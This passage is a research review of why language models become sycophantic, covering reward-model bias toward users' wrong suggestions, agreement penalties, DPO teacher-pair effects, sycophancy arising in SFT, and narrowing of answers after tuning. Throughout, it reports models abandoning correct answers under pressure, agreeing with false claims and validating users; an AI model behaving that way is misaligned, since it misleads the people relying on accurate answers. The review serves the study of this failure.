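Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, ran a test less open to these objections. They gave five reward models questions with fixed answer options and kept only the questions where the model scored the correct option highest. They then added a wrong suggestion to the user's message. Since only the user's message changed, differences in writing style between the options can't explain a change in ranking.

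An older reward model favored the user's wrong suggestion most often, 63% of the time, while the rates for the four newer ones ranged from 24% to 58%. Two of the newer models are built on Llama 3.1 8B, but their rates were 31% and 58%, so their developers' choices of data and training evidently matter. Better reward models have not yet eliminated the bias.

### Penalising agreement

If agreement earns too much reward, the obvious remedy is to subtract some. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that prevents tuning from increasing agreement with false claims. Among all models that agree no more often than the starting model, they look for the one closest in KL divergence to the ordinary tuned model. The solution is to subtract a penalty λ from the reward of each agreeing reply, where

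λ = (1/β) × ln(average weight of agreeing replies / average weight of correcting replies)

If this comes out negative, tuning is already reducing agreement and λ is set to zero. In the sugar example, the ratio is e and β is 1, so λ is 1. The penalty cancels the extra unit of reward, and agreement stays at 30% instead of rising to 54%. Tuning still favours the better-written replies among both the agreeing replies and the corrections.

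The penalty only stops flattery from growing, so a model that endorsed the parent's claim 30% of the time before tuning will still do so afterwards. Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would also be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues propose a single value that holds average agreement steady across all prompts containing false claims. Developers would still need to detect agreement reliably and to identify those prompts, because penalising agreement with true claims would teach the model to contradict users who are right.

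Fein and colleagues ran into a version of this last problem. They tried to remove the bias by finding and deleting a direction in the reward model's internal activity that corresponded to agreement. This method worked for simpler biases, such as a preference for answers of a certain length. But it could not reduce support for users' mistakes without other drawbacks, such as less support for users who were right.

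Papadatos and Freedman tested a penalty in an earlier paper, *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024). They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a reward model's internal activity, to score each reply for sycophancy. They then subtracted a multiple of this score from the reward. To see which replies the new reward favoured, they used 300 poems that users had said they liked or disliked. The chatbot OpenChat-3.5 wrote up to 32 comments on each poem, and they selected the comment with the highest reward.

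With the original reward from UltraRM, a model trained on human and AI-generated preferences, selecting from more comments made the chosen ones more sycophantic. Adding the penalty reversed this effect. With Starling-RM, a smaller reward model, selecting from more comments reduced sycophancy even under the original reward, and the penalty reduced it further. Papadatos and Freedman suggest that Starling-RM may have avoided human bias because it learned only from AI-generated preferences, or may have been too small to learn that bias. However, the chatbot that Starling-RM's developers trained by reinforcement learning, using Starling-RM's reward, was slightly more sycophantic than OpenChat-3.5, the model they started from.

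This is useful evidence that a penalty can work, but it does not test the penalty that Shapira and colleagues later derived. Papadatos and Freedman set the size of the penalty by hand. They had also trained their probe partly on comments about poems, so the test was close to its training data. Because they only selected among finished replies, the language model could not learn to fool the probe.

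Reinforcement learning does give it that opportunity. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) used an agreement penalty during training as one of five terms in the reward. The other four rewarded resisting pressure, following the evidence in the prompt, holding a consistent position and being factually correct. Sycophancy fell in all five models trained this way. In one of Sharma and colleagues' tests, where the user suggests a wrong answer, it fell by up to 17 percentage points. But the models had first gone through extra supervised fine-tuning on answers written without pressure, so the results don't show how much of the drop came from the penalty.

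Mohsin and colleagues also report that without a minimum length, the model drifted toward short, noncommittal replies. Their agreement penalty also penalizes hedging, because a model could otherwise avoid agreeing with users by never committing to anything. No one in these studies has run reinforcement learning with the minimal penalty itself, so it is still unknown whether that penalty would keep the other benefits of preference tuning, as the mathematics implies.

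### A rise without overt flattery in the data

All of this assumes that the preference data favour agreement. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where flattery rose even though the data did not favour agreement. The study used OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, which published checkpoints after SFT, direct preference optimization (DPO) and the final stage of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

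The researchers asked each checkpoint 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, and then objected to its answers. They used 11 objections, ranging from "Are you sure?" to claims that a textbook or an expert contradicted the model. None named an alternative answer. The SFT checkpoint abandoned correct answers 12% of the time, the DPO checkpoint 32% and the final model 33%. Other measurements of OLMo 3 conflict with this pattern.

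All the checkpoints initially got these 1,000 questions right, because Blank and colleagues had selected questions that every model in their study could answer. On the full MMLU test, accuracy rose slightly after DPO, from 56.3% to 57.5%. On the selected questions, preference tuning did not change the model's most common answer, but it made the model quicker to abandon that answer.

However, the rise depends on the kind of objection. In a further test, the user named a specific wrong option, for example by saying that an expert considered it correct. The SFT checkpoint gave in 97.5% of the time and the DPO checkpoint 96.7%. The SFT rate was already so high that preference tuning could hardly have increased it.

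The preference data did not obviously train the model to give in to users. Only 4% of the roughly 260,000 pairs came from conversations with more than one turn. A search found 11 in which the user corrected a fact, usually by asking the model to add a missing one. The preferred reply in those was simply a better response to the request.

Blank and colleagues also tested the explanation that Shapira and colleagues offer. They had the model Claude Sonnet 5 rate how far each reply endorsed the user's stance, without telling it which reply was preferred. Preferred replies showed agreement about as often as rejected ones (5.9% against 6.4%). When only one of the two replies endorsed the user's stance, that reply was the preferred one 87.3% of the time if the stance was true and 10.6% of the time if it was false.

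### Differences between teachers

The rise probably comes from how the developers chose preferred and rejected answers. For about half the pairs, they took the preferred answer from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and the rejected one from a small model, Qwen3 0.6B, without asking anyone to compare the two. They assumed the large model's answers would usually be better.

This approach assumes that preference tuning learns from the difference between two answers, even if neither is very good. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) illustrates this with an experiment in which the preferred answers had more bold-headed sections than the rejected ones. DPO made a small Llama model write more sections, even when the preferred answers had fewer than ideal.

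Something similar may happen with capitulation. On Blank and colleagues' test, Qwen3 32B capitulated 13.6% of the time and Qwen3 0.6B only 0.6%. A model trained only on pairs built from these two capitulated 35% of the time according to the paper's main text, or 38% according to its detailed results. Imitating the preferred answers would not by itself explain a rate so far above that of either model.

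Swapping the labels, so that the small model's answers became the preferred ones, reduced the rate to 0.6%. This is strong evidence that the direction of the comparison matters, but the swap also lowered the model's accuracy on the full MMLU test to 39%, partly because a fifth of its responses contained no readable answer within the short limit. When the user named a wrong option, the model still agreed with the user 82% of the time.

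Blank and colleagues repeated the experiment with teachers from three model families, training 15 models in all. The log of the ratio of the preferred teacher's capitulation rate to the rejected teacher's, ln(s_C/s_R), accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the tuned models' rates (R² = 0.76). The table gives some of their results, with each teacher's rate in brackets. The student's rate before DPO was 12.5%.

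| Teacher for preferred answers | Teacher for rejected answers | Student after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B (13.6%) | Qwen3 0.6B (0.6%) | 38.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (44.9%) | Llama 3.2 1B (24.2%) | 22.2% |
| OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | 17.9% |
| OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | 11.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B (24.2%) | Llama 3.1 8B (44.9%) | 5.1% |
| Qwen3 0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3 32B (13.6%) | 0.6% |

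In the Qwen3 and Llama pairs shown, the larger teacher also capitulates more, so the student might have been learning some other habit of large models. The OLMo 2 pairs help test this possibility because the larger model capitulates less, and training the student to prefer its answers did not raise the student's capitulation rate.

One pair of Qwen3 teachers is an exception. The 14B model capitulated slightly less often than the 4B model (5.3% against 6.7%), yet training the student to prefer the 14B model's answers doubled the student's rate to 24.5%. So although the ratio is a good predictor, it is probably not the whole cause. Obedience might also contribute, because several of the objections are orders, such as "Correct yourself immediately". A student that learns to follow instructions more closely from a better teacher could also become more likely to obey these orders.

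### Comparison or imitation

To test whether comparing preferred with rejected answers caused the rise, Blank and colleagues trained the same SFT checkpoint on only the preferred answers from OLMo 3's preference data. This ordinary fine-tuning raised capitulation from 12.5% to 21.3%, less than half of the rise under DPO. They also tried six other methods that learn from both good and bad examples (KTO, two versions of APO, IPO, ORPO and SimPO), which produced capitulation rates between 32% and 45%, at least as high as DPO's. One of them, APO Down, often left the model unable to give a readable answer, so its rate is unreliable, but the other five gave similar enough results to suggest that the problem isn't specific to DPO.

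Training on comparisons doesn't always increase capitulation. In the official version of Tülu 3 8B, from the same institute, the capitulation rate fell from 11.4% after SFT to 7.0% after DPO. Its preference data came from GPT-4-class judges choosing among answers from many models, so no single pair of teachers dominated. When Blank and colleagues kept Tülu's prompts but replaced the answers with ones from Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B, DPO raised the rate to 27%. The starting model, prompts and training method were much the same, so the source of the answers made the difference.

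The OLMo 3 data also fit this pattern. About half of the pairs came from a similar judging process with 23 models, and training on those pairs alone gave a capitulation rate of 21%. Blank and colleagues recommend taking both answers in a pair from models with similar capitulation rates, or having a judge select answers from a large pool.

Removing the worst examples is unlikely to be enough, because whatever teaches the model to capitulate seems to be spread thinly over the whole training set. Blank and colleagues compared each training pair with the change DPO makes to the model's internal activity and removed up to 60,000 of the pairs that matched it best, but capitulation barely changed. Training on random samples of the Qwen3 pairs raised the capitulation rate gradually, to 14% with 10,000 pairs, 27% with 50,000 and 33% with 100,000.

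In other datasets, the push toward sycophancy may be concentrated in fewer pairs. Logit-linear selection scores a preference pair by how much an instruction to behave in a certain way would raise a model's probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) applied this method to an older dataset, Tülu 2.5, and reports that DPO on the selected pairs made several models more sycophantic than DPO on random pairs did. Blank and colleagues got a similar result with Tülu 2.5, but found that the method made almost no difference on the Qwen3 pairs. They think this is because every pair contrasts the same two teachers, so no subset stands out.

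### How this differs from rater bias

Shapira and colleagues attribute the problem to biased raters, in which case better raters would solve or at least reduce it. That remedy doesn't apply to the Qwen3 half of OLMo 3's data, which has no raters. The label there depends only on which model wrote the answer, and when the two answers differ in whether they agree with a false claim, the preferred one usually corrects it.

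The reweighting formula can still describe what happened. DPO has no separate reward model, but it implicitly gives each reply a reward proportional to the logarithm of the factor by which tuning has multiplied the reply's probability. When one teacher writes all the preferred answers and another writes all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the labels is the logarithm of the reply's probability under the first teacher divided by its probability under the second. A capitulating reply is more probable under Qwen3 32B than under Qwen3 0.6B, so this reward favours capitulation, even though the training pairs contain no examples of it.

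Shapira and colleagues' theory doesn't explain how training on one prompt affects a model's answers to another. Their proofs treat the reward on each prompt separately, so comparisons about recipes or computer code would have no effect on what happens when a user disputes an exam answer. Blank and colleagues' results suggest that training does carry over between prompts in real models. How ordinary-looking answers pass on a tendency to give in is still unclear, and the evidence so far comes from student models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answering multiple-choice questions.

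Human raters might also have influenced the result indirectly. Qwen3 32B went through its own post-training before it wrote answers for OLMo 3, and its tendency to capitulate could have come from human preferences at that stage. It could equally have come from example answers or pretraining text.

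## The case that flattery is learned before preference tuning

Preference tuning can't have taught a model something it already did before tuning, so several groups have looked for sycophancy at earlier stages, starting with base models. Many base models side with the user, but it is debatable whether this counts as flattery.

### Agreement without any tuning

The first evidence came from Anthropic's *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2022). In its prompts, a user gives a short biography, states an opinion about politics, philosophy or research on language processing, and asks whether the model agrees with a claim on the same subject. Each question has two options and no correct answer, so a model that ignored the biography would side with the user about half the time.

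They tested models of up to 52 billion parameters after different amounts of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), including none. Agreement with users rose steeply with model size but barely changed with the number of RLHF steps. Among the largest models, the one with no RLHF agreed somewhat less than the others, but further steps had no consistent effect. In the 22-billion-parameter models, agreement fell slightly as RLHF went on. Many people have nonetheless cited the paper as proof that RLHF causes sycophancy.

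An independent researcher found the result for base models puzzling, because a base model only predicts text, and labeling the speakers "Human" and "Assistant" gives little reason to be sure that the Assistant shares the Human's opinions. In 2023 this researcher tested OpenAI's models on the language-processing questions. The base model davinci gave the user's side an average probability of 53.7%, and the newer davinci-002 gave it 53.5%. Larger base models agreed with the user no more than smaller ones did. An OpenAI employee reported 56.7% for the base version of GPT-4. Strong agreement appeared only in text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions.

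One suggestion was that Anthropic's "zero-step" models weren't base models. In earlier work, Anthropic had started RLHF from a model fine-tuned to behave as if it had just read 14 conversations with a polite, helpful assistant, which might have taught it to agree. But the 2022 paper describes the zero-step models as pretrained only, and Perez later confirmed that they had no such fine-tuning. The independent researcher also tried a different scoring method and Anthropic's exact wording before the answer, but neither closed the gap. Differences in the two companies' pretraining data may explain the gap, but neither company has released its data.

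Perez and colleagues were not surprised by the agreement, because internet text includes many conversations between people with similar views, for example on Reddit. A base model trained on such text will predict that the second speaker agrees with the first, just as it will predict that a conservative column reaches a conservative conclusion. If they are right, the model is continuing a biased text, and how much it agrees should depend on the kind of text the prompt resembles.

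Even so, if a model learned to flatter from forum conversations, preference tuning could amplify that tendency, as Shapira and colleagues' formula implies.

### Instruction tuning on its own

The OpenAI results suggested that training to follow instructions mattered more than pretraining. Wei, Huang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023). They compared PaLM base models, which had up to 540 billion parameters, with Flan-PaLM, the same models after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on instructions. Neither had been through preference tuning.

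On Perez and colleagues' questions, instruction tuning increased agreement with the user in every model, by an average of 26% in the smallest, which had 8 billion parameters. Agreement also rose with size among the base models, by 19.8% from 8 billion to 62 billion parameters and by a further 10% at 540 billion. Without the user's biography, the models showed no preference for the side the user would have taken. Wei and colleagues suspect that the instruction data did not teach the models to distinguish a user's opinions from their instructions.

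The Flan-PaLM tests also included 2,500 false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. When the prompt gave no user opinion, all but the smallest model rejected nearly all of them. When the user claimed to be a professor of mathematics who agreed with the sum, the models tended to accept it. Deference on such questions can't come from ignorance or from a lack of settled answers.

More SFT removed much of the problem. Wei and colleagues turned 17 public datasets into true and false claims, for example that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. They added a user who agreed or disagreed at random, so that the user's opinion was no guide to the right answer. They also dropped every claim the model had judged wrongly when no opinion was given, because a model that doesn't know the truth can't learn that the truth is independent of what the user thinks.

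The extra training took about 20 minutes on 64 chips for the smallest model. It reduced agreement with the user on the opinion questions by 4.7 to 10%, although the new data contained no such questions. On the false sums, the larger models became almost perfectly accurate whatever the user thought. The smallest model got worse and agreed with every false sum, perhaps because it had guessed many of its original answers and so the filter had not worked. SFT can therefore teach deference or reduce it, depending on the examples.

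### Three open models, stage by stage

Flan-PaLM had no preference stage, so its results can't show how much flattery preference tuning would have added. Yang and colleagues measured this directly by testing each published checkpoint of three open models: Hugging Face's SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B, and Tülu 3 8B, which is built on Meta's base model Llama 3.1 8B.

Their first test, SycEval, measures how often a model abandons a correct answer. It used 500 maths problems and 500 medical questions. Whenever the model answered correctly, GPT-5.5 invented a wrong answer and supplied four kinds of support for it: a plain contradiction, a claim to be an expert, an explanation and a fake citation. The test used each one twice, once as an objection to the model's answer and once as a note before the question in a new conversation. The score therefore combines cases where the model gave up an answer it had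 already stated with cases where it went along with a wrong answer suggested beforehand.

The second test reuses Perez and colleagues' opinion questions, on which a score of 50% is neutral. The third is ELEPHANT, a benchmark of social sycophancy. Its score here is the average of four rates: how often the model validates people who ask for advice, avoids giving them direct guidance, validates posters whom the Reddit forum blamed, and accepts doubtful assumptions in a user's statement. All scores below are percentages, and higher scores mean more sycophancy.

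| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference tuning | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning correct answers | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Agreeing with opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Social sycophancy | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
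| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference tuning raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. It lowered the score in four others and left one unchanged, so the average change across all nine was only about 0.3 points. Three of the four rises were in OLMo 3, whose preference data Blank and colleagues blamed for its capitulation. The fourth rise, and the largest, was 7.2 points for Tülu 3 on opinions. It came mostly from the philosophy questions, where SFT had made little difference.

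Social sycophancy is the clearest evidence that flattery is learned before preference tuning. It rose by 27 to 35 points at SFT and then hardly changed. The base models validated the user in 37% to 47% of their coherent replies to requests for advice, compared with 65% to 84% after SFT and 19% for humans.

The four-part average leaves out some effects of preference tuning. On the Reddit posts, this tuning made OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 avoid direct guidance 18 and 16 points more often, respectively, but it made OLMo 3 accept the poster's framing 17 points less often. If the average included all seven rates that Yang and colleagues measured on these questions, Tülu 3's would rise slightly instead of falling slightly, but the jump at SFT would still be far larger.

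On SycEval, the three base models had the highest overall rates of sycophancy, but SFT lowered the rate only on the maths problems, by 27 to 30 points. On the medical questions, SFT raised it by about 20 points in SmolLM3 and 18 in Tülu 3, and hardly changed it in OLMo 3. Preference tuning then reduced the medical rate in all three. SFT may have helped only with maths because a model can recheck a calculation but has only its memory to set against an invented medical citation.

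The prompt may also be a large part of the reason base models score high on SycEval. Base models have no chat format, so Yang and colleagues wrote the exchange as plain text and, after the objection, ended it with the words "Revised Answer:". A base model is likely to continue that text with a different answer. Yao and colleagues tested for capitulation in another way and found it largely absent from base models. The high SycEval scores are therefore weak evidence that models learn to give in during pretraining.

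SmolLM3 offers a better starting point because Hugging Face also published a checkpoint from mid-training, a phase between ordinary pretraining and SFT that, for this model, used worked reasoning. That checkpoint abandoned correct answers 24.5% of the time, and SFT raised the rate to 53.4%. But the checkpoint already agreed with users' opinions 96.1% of the time, more than any later version.

The largest increase in agreement late in training also came outside preference tuning. OLMo 3's agreement with opinions rose by 11.7 points in its final stage, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, where no rater compares answers. Yang and colleagues do not explain this rise.

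### Scoring the training data

To see which examples might be responsible, Yang and colleagues looked inside the finished models. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers took 450 of the opinion questions and recorded the activations at one layer twice, once with the letter of the agreeing option as the answer and once with the other letter. They then calculated

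v = average of [a(question, agreeing letter) − a(question, disagreeing letter)]

where a stands for the activations at the answer letter. Both terms use the same question, so most of what has nothing to do with the answer cancels out. The result, v, is a direction in the model's activations that should correspond to agreeing with the user.

To check this, they added a multiple of v to the activations while the model replied to 20 users seeking approval for something, such as a weak wedding toast. Another model rated the replies for sycophancy from 0 to 100. The average score rose from 23 to about 50 in SmolLM3 and from about 22 to 42 in Tülu 3, but only from 27 to 28 in OLMo 3.

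They then gave every sampled training example x a score:

s(x) = (ā(x) − μ) · v̂

Here ā(x) is the average activation over the example, μ is the average over all the sampled training data, and v̂ is v scaled to length one. A positive score means the example lies further toward agreement than the average example.

SFT and preference examples had similar scores. Both averaged 0.025 in SmolLM3. The SFT and preference averages were 0.052 and 0.066 in OLMo 3, and 0.014 and 0.001 in Tülu 3. Ordinary pretraining text scored below zero in all three.

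SFT also used far more examples than preference tuning. Counting repeated passes through the data, there were 43 SFT examples per preference pair for SmolLM3, 17 for OLMo 3 and 7 for Tülu 3. (Tülu 3 8B used 273,000 preference pairs, well below the textbook's round figure of a million for the recipe.) The four highest-scoring datasets for each model were all SFT datasets. Yang and colleagues conclude that models probably get most of their exposure to sycophancy during SFT.

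The scores are a doubtful measure of flattery, though. The top dataset for both OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 consists of arithmetic word problems. In a typical one, a farmer named Mr. Johnson weighs his cattle to check a news report, and the answer shows the arithmetic without flattering anyone. Yang and colleagues observe that high-scoring examples often contain named people and cheerful words such as "glad" and "fun", so the direction may partly reflect tone. For Tülu 3, the ranking of datasets also depends on which checkpoint supplies the direction, with a correlation of only 0.18 between the rankings from the base and final models.

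Counting examples also leaves out the contrast within each preference pair. For all three models, the preferred answers scored higher than the rejected ones, by 0.020 to 0.025 on average. Blank and colleagues' experiments show that such a slight but consistent difference can change a model's behaviour considerably. But the difference was largest for SmolLM3, whose scores did not rise on any of the behaviour tests after preference tuning. Those tests are better evidence than the answers' scores, and they support an earlier origin more strongly for social sycophancy than for the other two kinds.

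### Thirty lineages

Three models are too few to establish a general pattern. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) followed 741 checkpoints, 504 of them from pretraining. These came from 30 lineages, where a lineage is the series of checkpoints that leads to one released model. The largest model had 70 billion parameters.

Huang and Cai wrote the assistant's first answer themselves, so that every checkpoint started from the same one. Their main test used 240 short accounts of something the narrator had done, such as baking peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The assistant's first verdict was either "wrong" or "acceptable", and each checkpoint saw both versions. The user then stated an opinion, challenged the verdict or made a neutral remark about having looked at the question again that evening. Huang and Cai measured how likely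 the model was to switch verdicts, and defined capitulation to an opposing opinion as

S = average of [P(switch after opposing opinion) − P(switch after neutral remark)]

taking the average over both first verdicts and all the accounts. Subtracting the second term matters a great deal. At the end of its first pretraining stage, OLMo 3 7B switched 46% of the time after the neutral remark, so a simple count of switches would have treated instability as sycophancy.

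Most lineages began yielding to users before post-training, though at different points. In OLMo 3 7B, S jumped from 0.24 to 0.59 within the first 2,000 steps of mid-training, when the developers added data that included instructions. Part of this jump came from the model switching less often after the neutral remark. K2-Horizon 3.7B already yielded at its first published checkpoint. Apertus 8B, an open model from Switzerland, had an S of only 0.10 at the end of pretraining, which rose to 0.27 after SFT and 0.30 in the released model.

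S changed by a median of 0.11 between the base model and the released one, rising in some lineages and falling in others. OLMo 3 7B Instruct, which answers directly, capitulated less than its base model, while OLMo 3 7B Think, which reasons at length before answering, capitulated more than the same base. S changed by no more than about 0.15 in either version.

A smaller test on factual claims gives less support to the view that flattery comes early. Huang and Cai ran it on ten released models and their bases, using plain "User" and "Assistant" labels in the conversations. S rose between base and release in all five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and fell in all five larger ones. In Meta's own chat version of Llama 3.1, for example, S rose from 0.06 to 0.22 at 8 billion parameters but fell from 0.20 to 0.09 at 70 billion. When the researchers used each model's own chat format instead,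 S still rose in the small models, but the results for the large ones varied. Small Llama models therefore seem to acquire most of their capitulation on facts after pretraining, though these figures don't separate SFT from preference tuning.

### Which questions a model yields on

A model's average can stay the same while the questions on which it gives in change. To test for this, Huang and Cai tried to predict how much a released model would yield on each question from the behaviour of an earlier checkpoint. They first made the prediction using only the earlier checkpoint's answers without pressure, then added how much it yielded under pressure, and calculated

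I = 1 − (error with yielding included / error without it)

The errors are sums of squares over questions held out from the fitting. I is 0 if knowing how the earlier checkpoint yielded adds nothing to the prediction, and 1 if it makes the prediction perfect.

Base models had almost no predictive value, with a median I of 0.03 across 29 lineages. For OLMo 3 7B Instruct, the value of I rose from 0.09 at the base model to 0.53 after SFT and 0.92 after preference tuning. For Tülu 3 8B, it rose from 0.01 to 0.39 and then 0.78. Much of the pattern of yielding therefore forms during SFT, and preference tuning then changes it substantially, even where the average barely changes.

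Models from the same base also yield on different questions. Hermes 3 and Meta's chat model both start from Llama 3.1 8B, but on the peanut account, an opposing opinion raised the chance of switching from 12% to 94% in Hermes 3 and only from 49% to 60% in Meta's model. OLMo 3 has experimental versions that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with no SFT or preference tuning. They kept much more of the original pattern, with I between 0.33 and 0.94 for the base model.

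An auditor looking for a model's weak points would therefore do better to test its previous checkpoint than another model with the same base. Huang and Cai listed the 20% of questions on which Tülu 3 70B yielded most. A list of the same length from its preference-tuned checkpoint contained 90% of those questions, while one from another model with the same base contained 50%. A random list would contain 20%.

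This limits what the early-origin view can explain. A model's average tendency to yield may be largely set before preference tuning, but whether it yields on a particular question often isn't.

### Who wrote the examples

Yang and colleagues argue that if flattery comes mainly from pretraining and SFT, developers' choices of training data are more to blame than users' preferences. But older, preference-tuned models wrote many of the SFT examples, so raters may still be an indirect source of the flattery. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure this influence, because the developers of those older models haven't published their full training recipes.

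The same problem affects pretraining. OLMo 3's mid-training data include Tülu 3's SFT examples converted to plain text, and reasoning written by Google's Gemini and Alibaba's QwQ. Its "base" model has therefore already learned from the output of assistants. The jump that Huang and Cai found at this point is good evidence that instruction data can teach a model to yield, but poor evidence that ordinary web text does.

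Inherited preferences are a weaker explanation for Flan-PaLM's deference. Its instruction data came mostly from academic language tasks and predated ChatGPT, yet instruction tuning still made it much more deferential. SFT can therefore increase agreement without inherited preferences, although they may well contribute to the warm, validating replies of newer models.

Another difficulty is that base models are often incoherent. Only 15 to 48% of their replies on ELEPHANT were coherent and relevant, and those replies may not be typical of what the models would say if they could answer reliably. When Yang and colleagues asked for a bare verdict on both sides of a quarrel, OLMo 3's base model cleared both parties in 98.6% of cases and SmolLM3's in 0.1%. Each model gave almost the same verdict whatever the story. The size of the jump at SFT is therefore uncertain, because SFT also teaches the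 model how to answer at all. The comparison between SFT and preference tuning doesn't have this problem, since both checkpoints give coherent replies.

Yang and colleagues' models are also small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Huang and Cai tested larger ones, but neither study includes the leading commercial models, which go through many more rounds of training. Yang and colleagues' three models were each trained for a single pass through at most 273,000 preference pairs. In Shapira and colleagues' formula, the effect of a biased reward depends on how hard the developer optimises for it, so the small changes in these models don't rule out large ones in a model trained for much longer on users' approval.

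## The case that tuning narrows answers toward the typical one

Tests of flattery include a user's view or objection in the conversation. Many questions contain neither, and on those tuning seems to push a model toward its typical answer. In extreme cases, which researchers call mode collapse, a model gives the same answer almost every time even though many others would be just as good. The "sharpened" model in the sugar example behaves this way.

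### Why tuning narrows answers

Reward maximisation is itself one cause of narrowing, because under the reweighting formula strong optimisation turns a slight preference into near-certainty. Suppose the starting model gives two replies equally often, and 55% of raters prefer one of them. The preferred reply's reward is higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. At β = 1, that reply makes up 55% of the tuned model's replies. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) used β = 20, at which it would make up 98%.

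*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the penalty for straying from the starting model opposes this pressure but doesn't remove it. A developer who sets the penalty too low therefore still gets a collapsed model.

Raters may add a second push. Psychologists have long found that people like familiar text and more readily believe what is easy to read. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call the resulting preference for conventional replies typicality bias. They measure how typical a reply is by its probability under a base model, and write the reward as

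r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln p_base(y) + ε

Here r_true is how good the reply really is, α is the strength of the bias, and ε is a noise term that is the same for every reply to a given prompt. Putting this reward into the reweighting formula, with the base model as the starting point, gives

p_tuned(y) ∝ p_base(y)^(1 + αβ) × exp(β r_true(y))

(Zhang and colleagues use β for the weight of the penalty, so their exponent is 1 + α/β.) If several replies are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, and only the exponent changes their relative shares. Suppose a base model asked for a metaphor about time compares it to a river in 50% of replies, a thief in 30% and a weaver in 20%. An exponent of 2 raises the river's share to 66%, and an exponent of 5 raises it to 92%. The ranking never changes, so the base model's most common answer remains the most common.

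To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters score replies separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of replies that answered the same prompt and had equal correctness scores, the more probable reply tended to get the higher helpfulness score. The estimate of α was 0.57 using one base model's probabilities and 0.65 using another's, each with a margin of 0.07.

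This is good evidence that raters favour typical text, but weaker evidence of how much that matters in training. Two equally correct replies can still differ in clarity, and the clearer one is probably also more predictable. The estimates also use the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole reply, so inserting 0.57 into the exponent would not give the amount of narrowing.

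### How much variety tuning removes

In one of the first careful measurements, Kirk and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, then trained it further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They sampled 16 summaries per post from each version, for 500 posts. The RLHF summaries were better but varied much less in wording and meaning. They contradicted one another about as often as the summaries from the model before RLHF.

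Two of their results fit the theory less well. Early runs on general instructions showed no meaningful difference in diversity, perhaps because the measures suit short texts. Strengthening the penalty for diverging from the starting model should have preserved diversity, but it reduced it further.

Different companies' models also give similar answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests from real users, 50 times each. They converted each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the embeddings on a scale where 1 means identical. In 79% of model-request combinations, the model's replies had an average similarity above 0.8. Replies from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models gave the same motto, word for word, when asked for one about success and wealth.

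Replies to the same request share a topic and a format, so they can reach a similarity of 0.8 even when they express different ideas. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that 20–32% of pairs expressing different ideas pass that threshold. Jiang and colleagues' pairs pass it two to three times as often, so there is still some convergence, but it is hard to say whether that much is unusual without human replies to the same requests.

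Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors for time from 15 newer models, and 80.5% compared time to a river, as did 90.2% of responses from the original study. However, time was among the least varied of the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried, and the remaining replies contained many other comparisons.

The evidence above doesn't show which training stage is responsible. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how much replies varied in meaning at each training stage of OLMo 3 7B, using 16 replies per prompt on 15 tasks. Zhang and colleagues did the same for poems by Tülu 3 70B, which starts from Llama 3.1 70B. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, gave the Tülu 3 70B checkpoints short descriptions of real people in 12 countries, asked how each person would answer the World Values Survey, and measured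 the spread (standard deviation) of the answers. The table gives each result as a percentage of the base model's.

| Model and task | After supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | After direct preference optimization (DPO) |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 Think, 15 tasks | 38% | 34% |
| OLMo 3 Instruct, 15 tasks | 62% | 39% |
| Tülu 3 70B, poems | 46% | 24% |
| Tülu 3 70B, survey answers | 48% | 52% |

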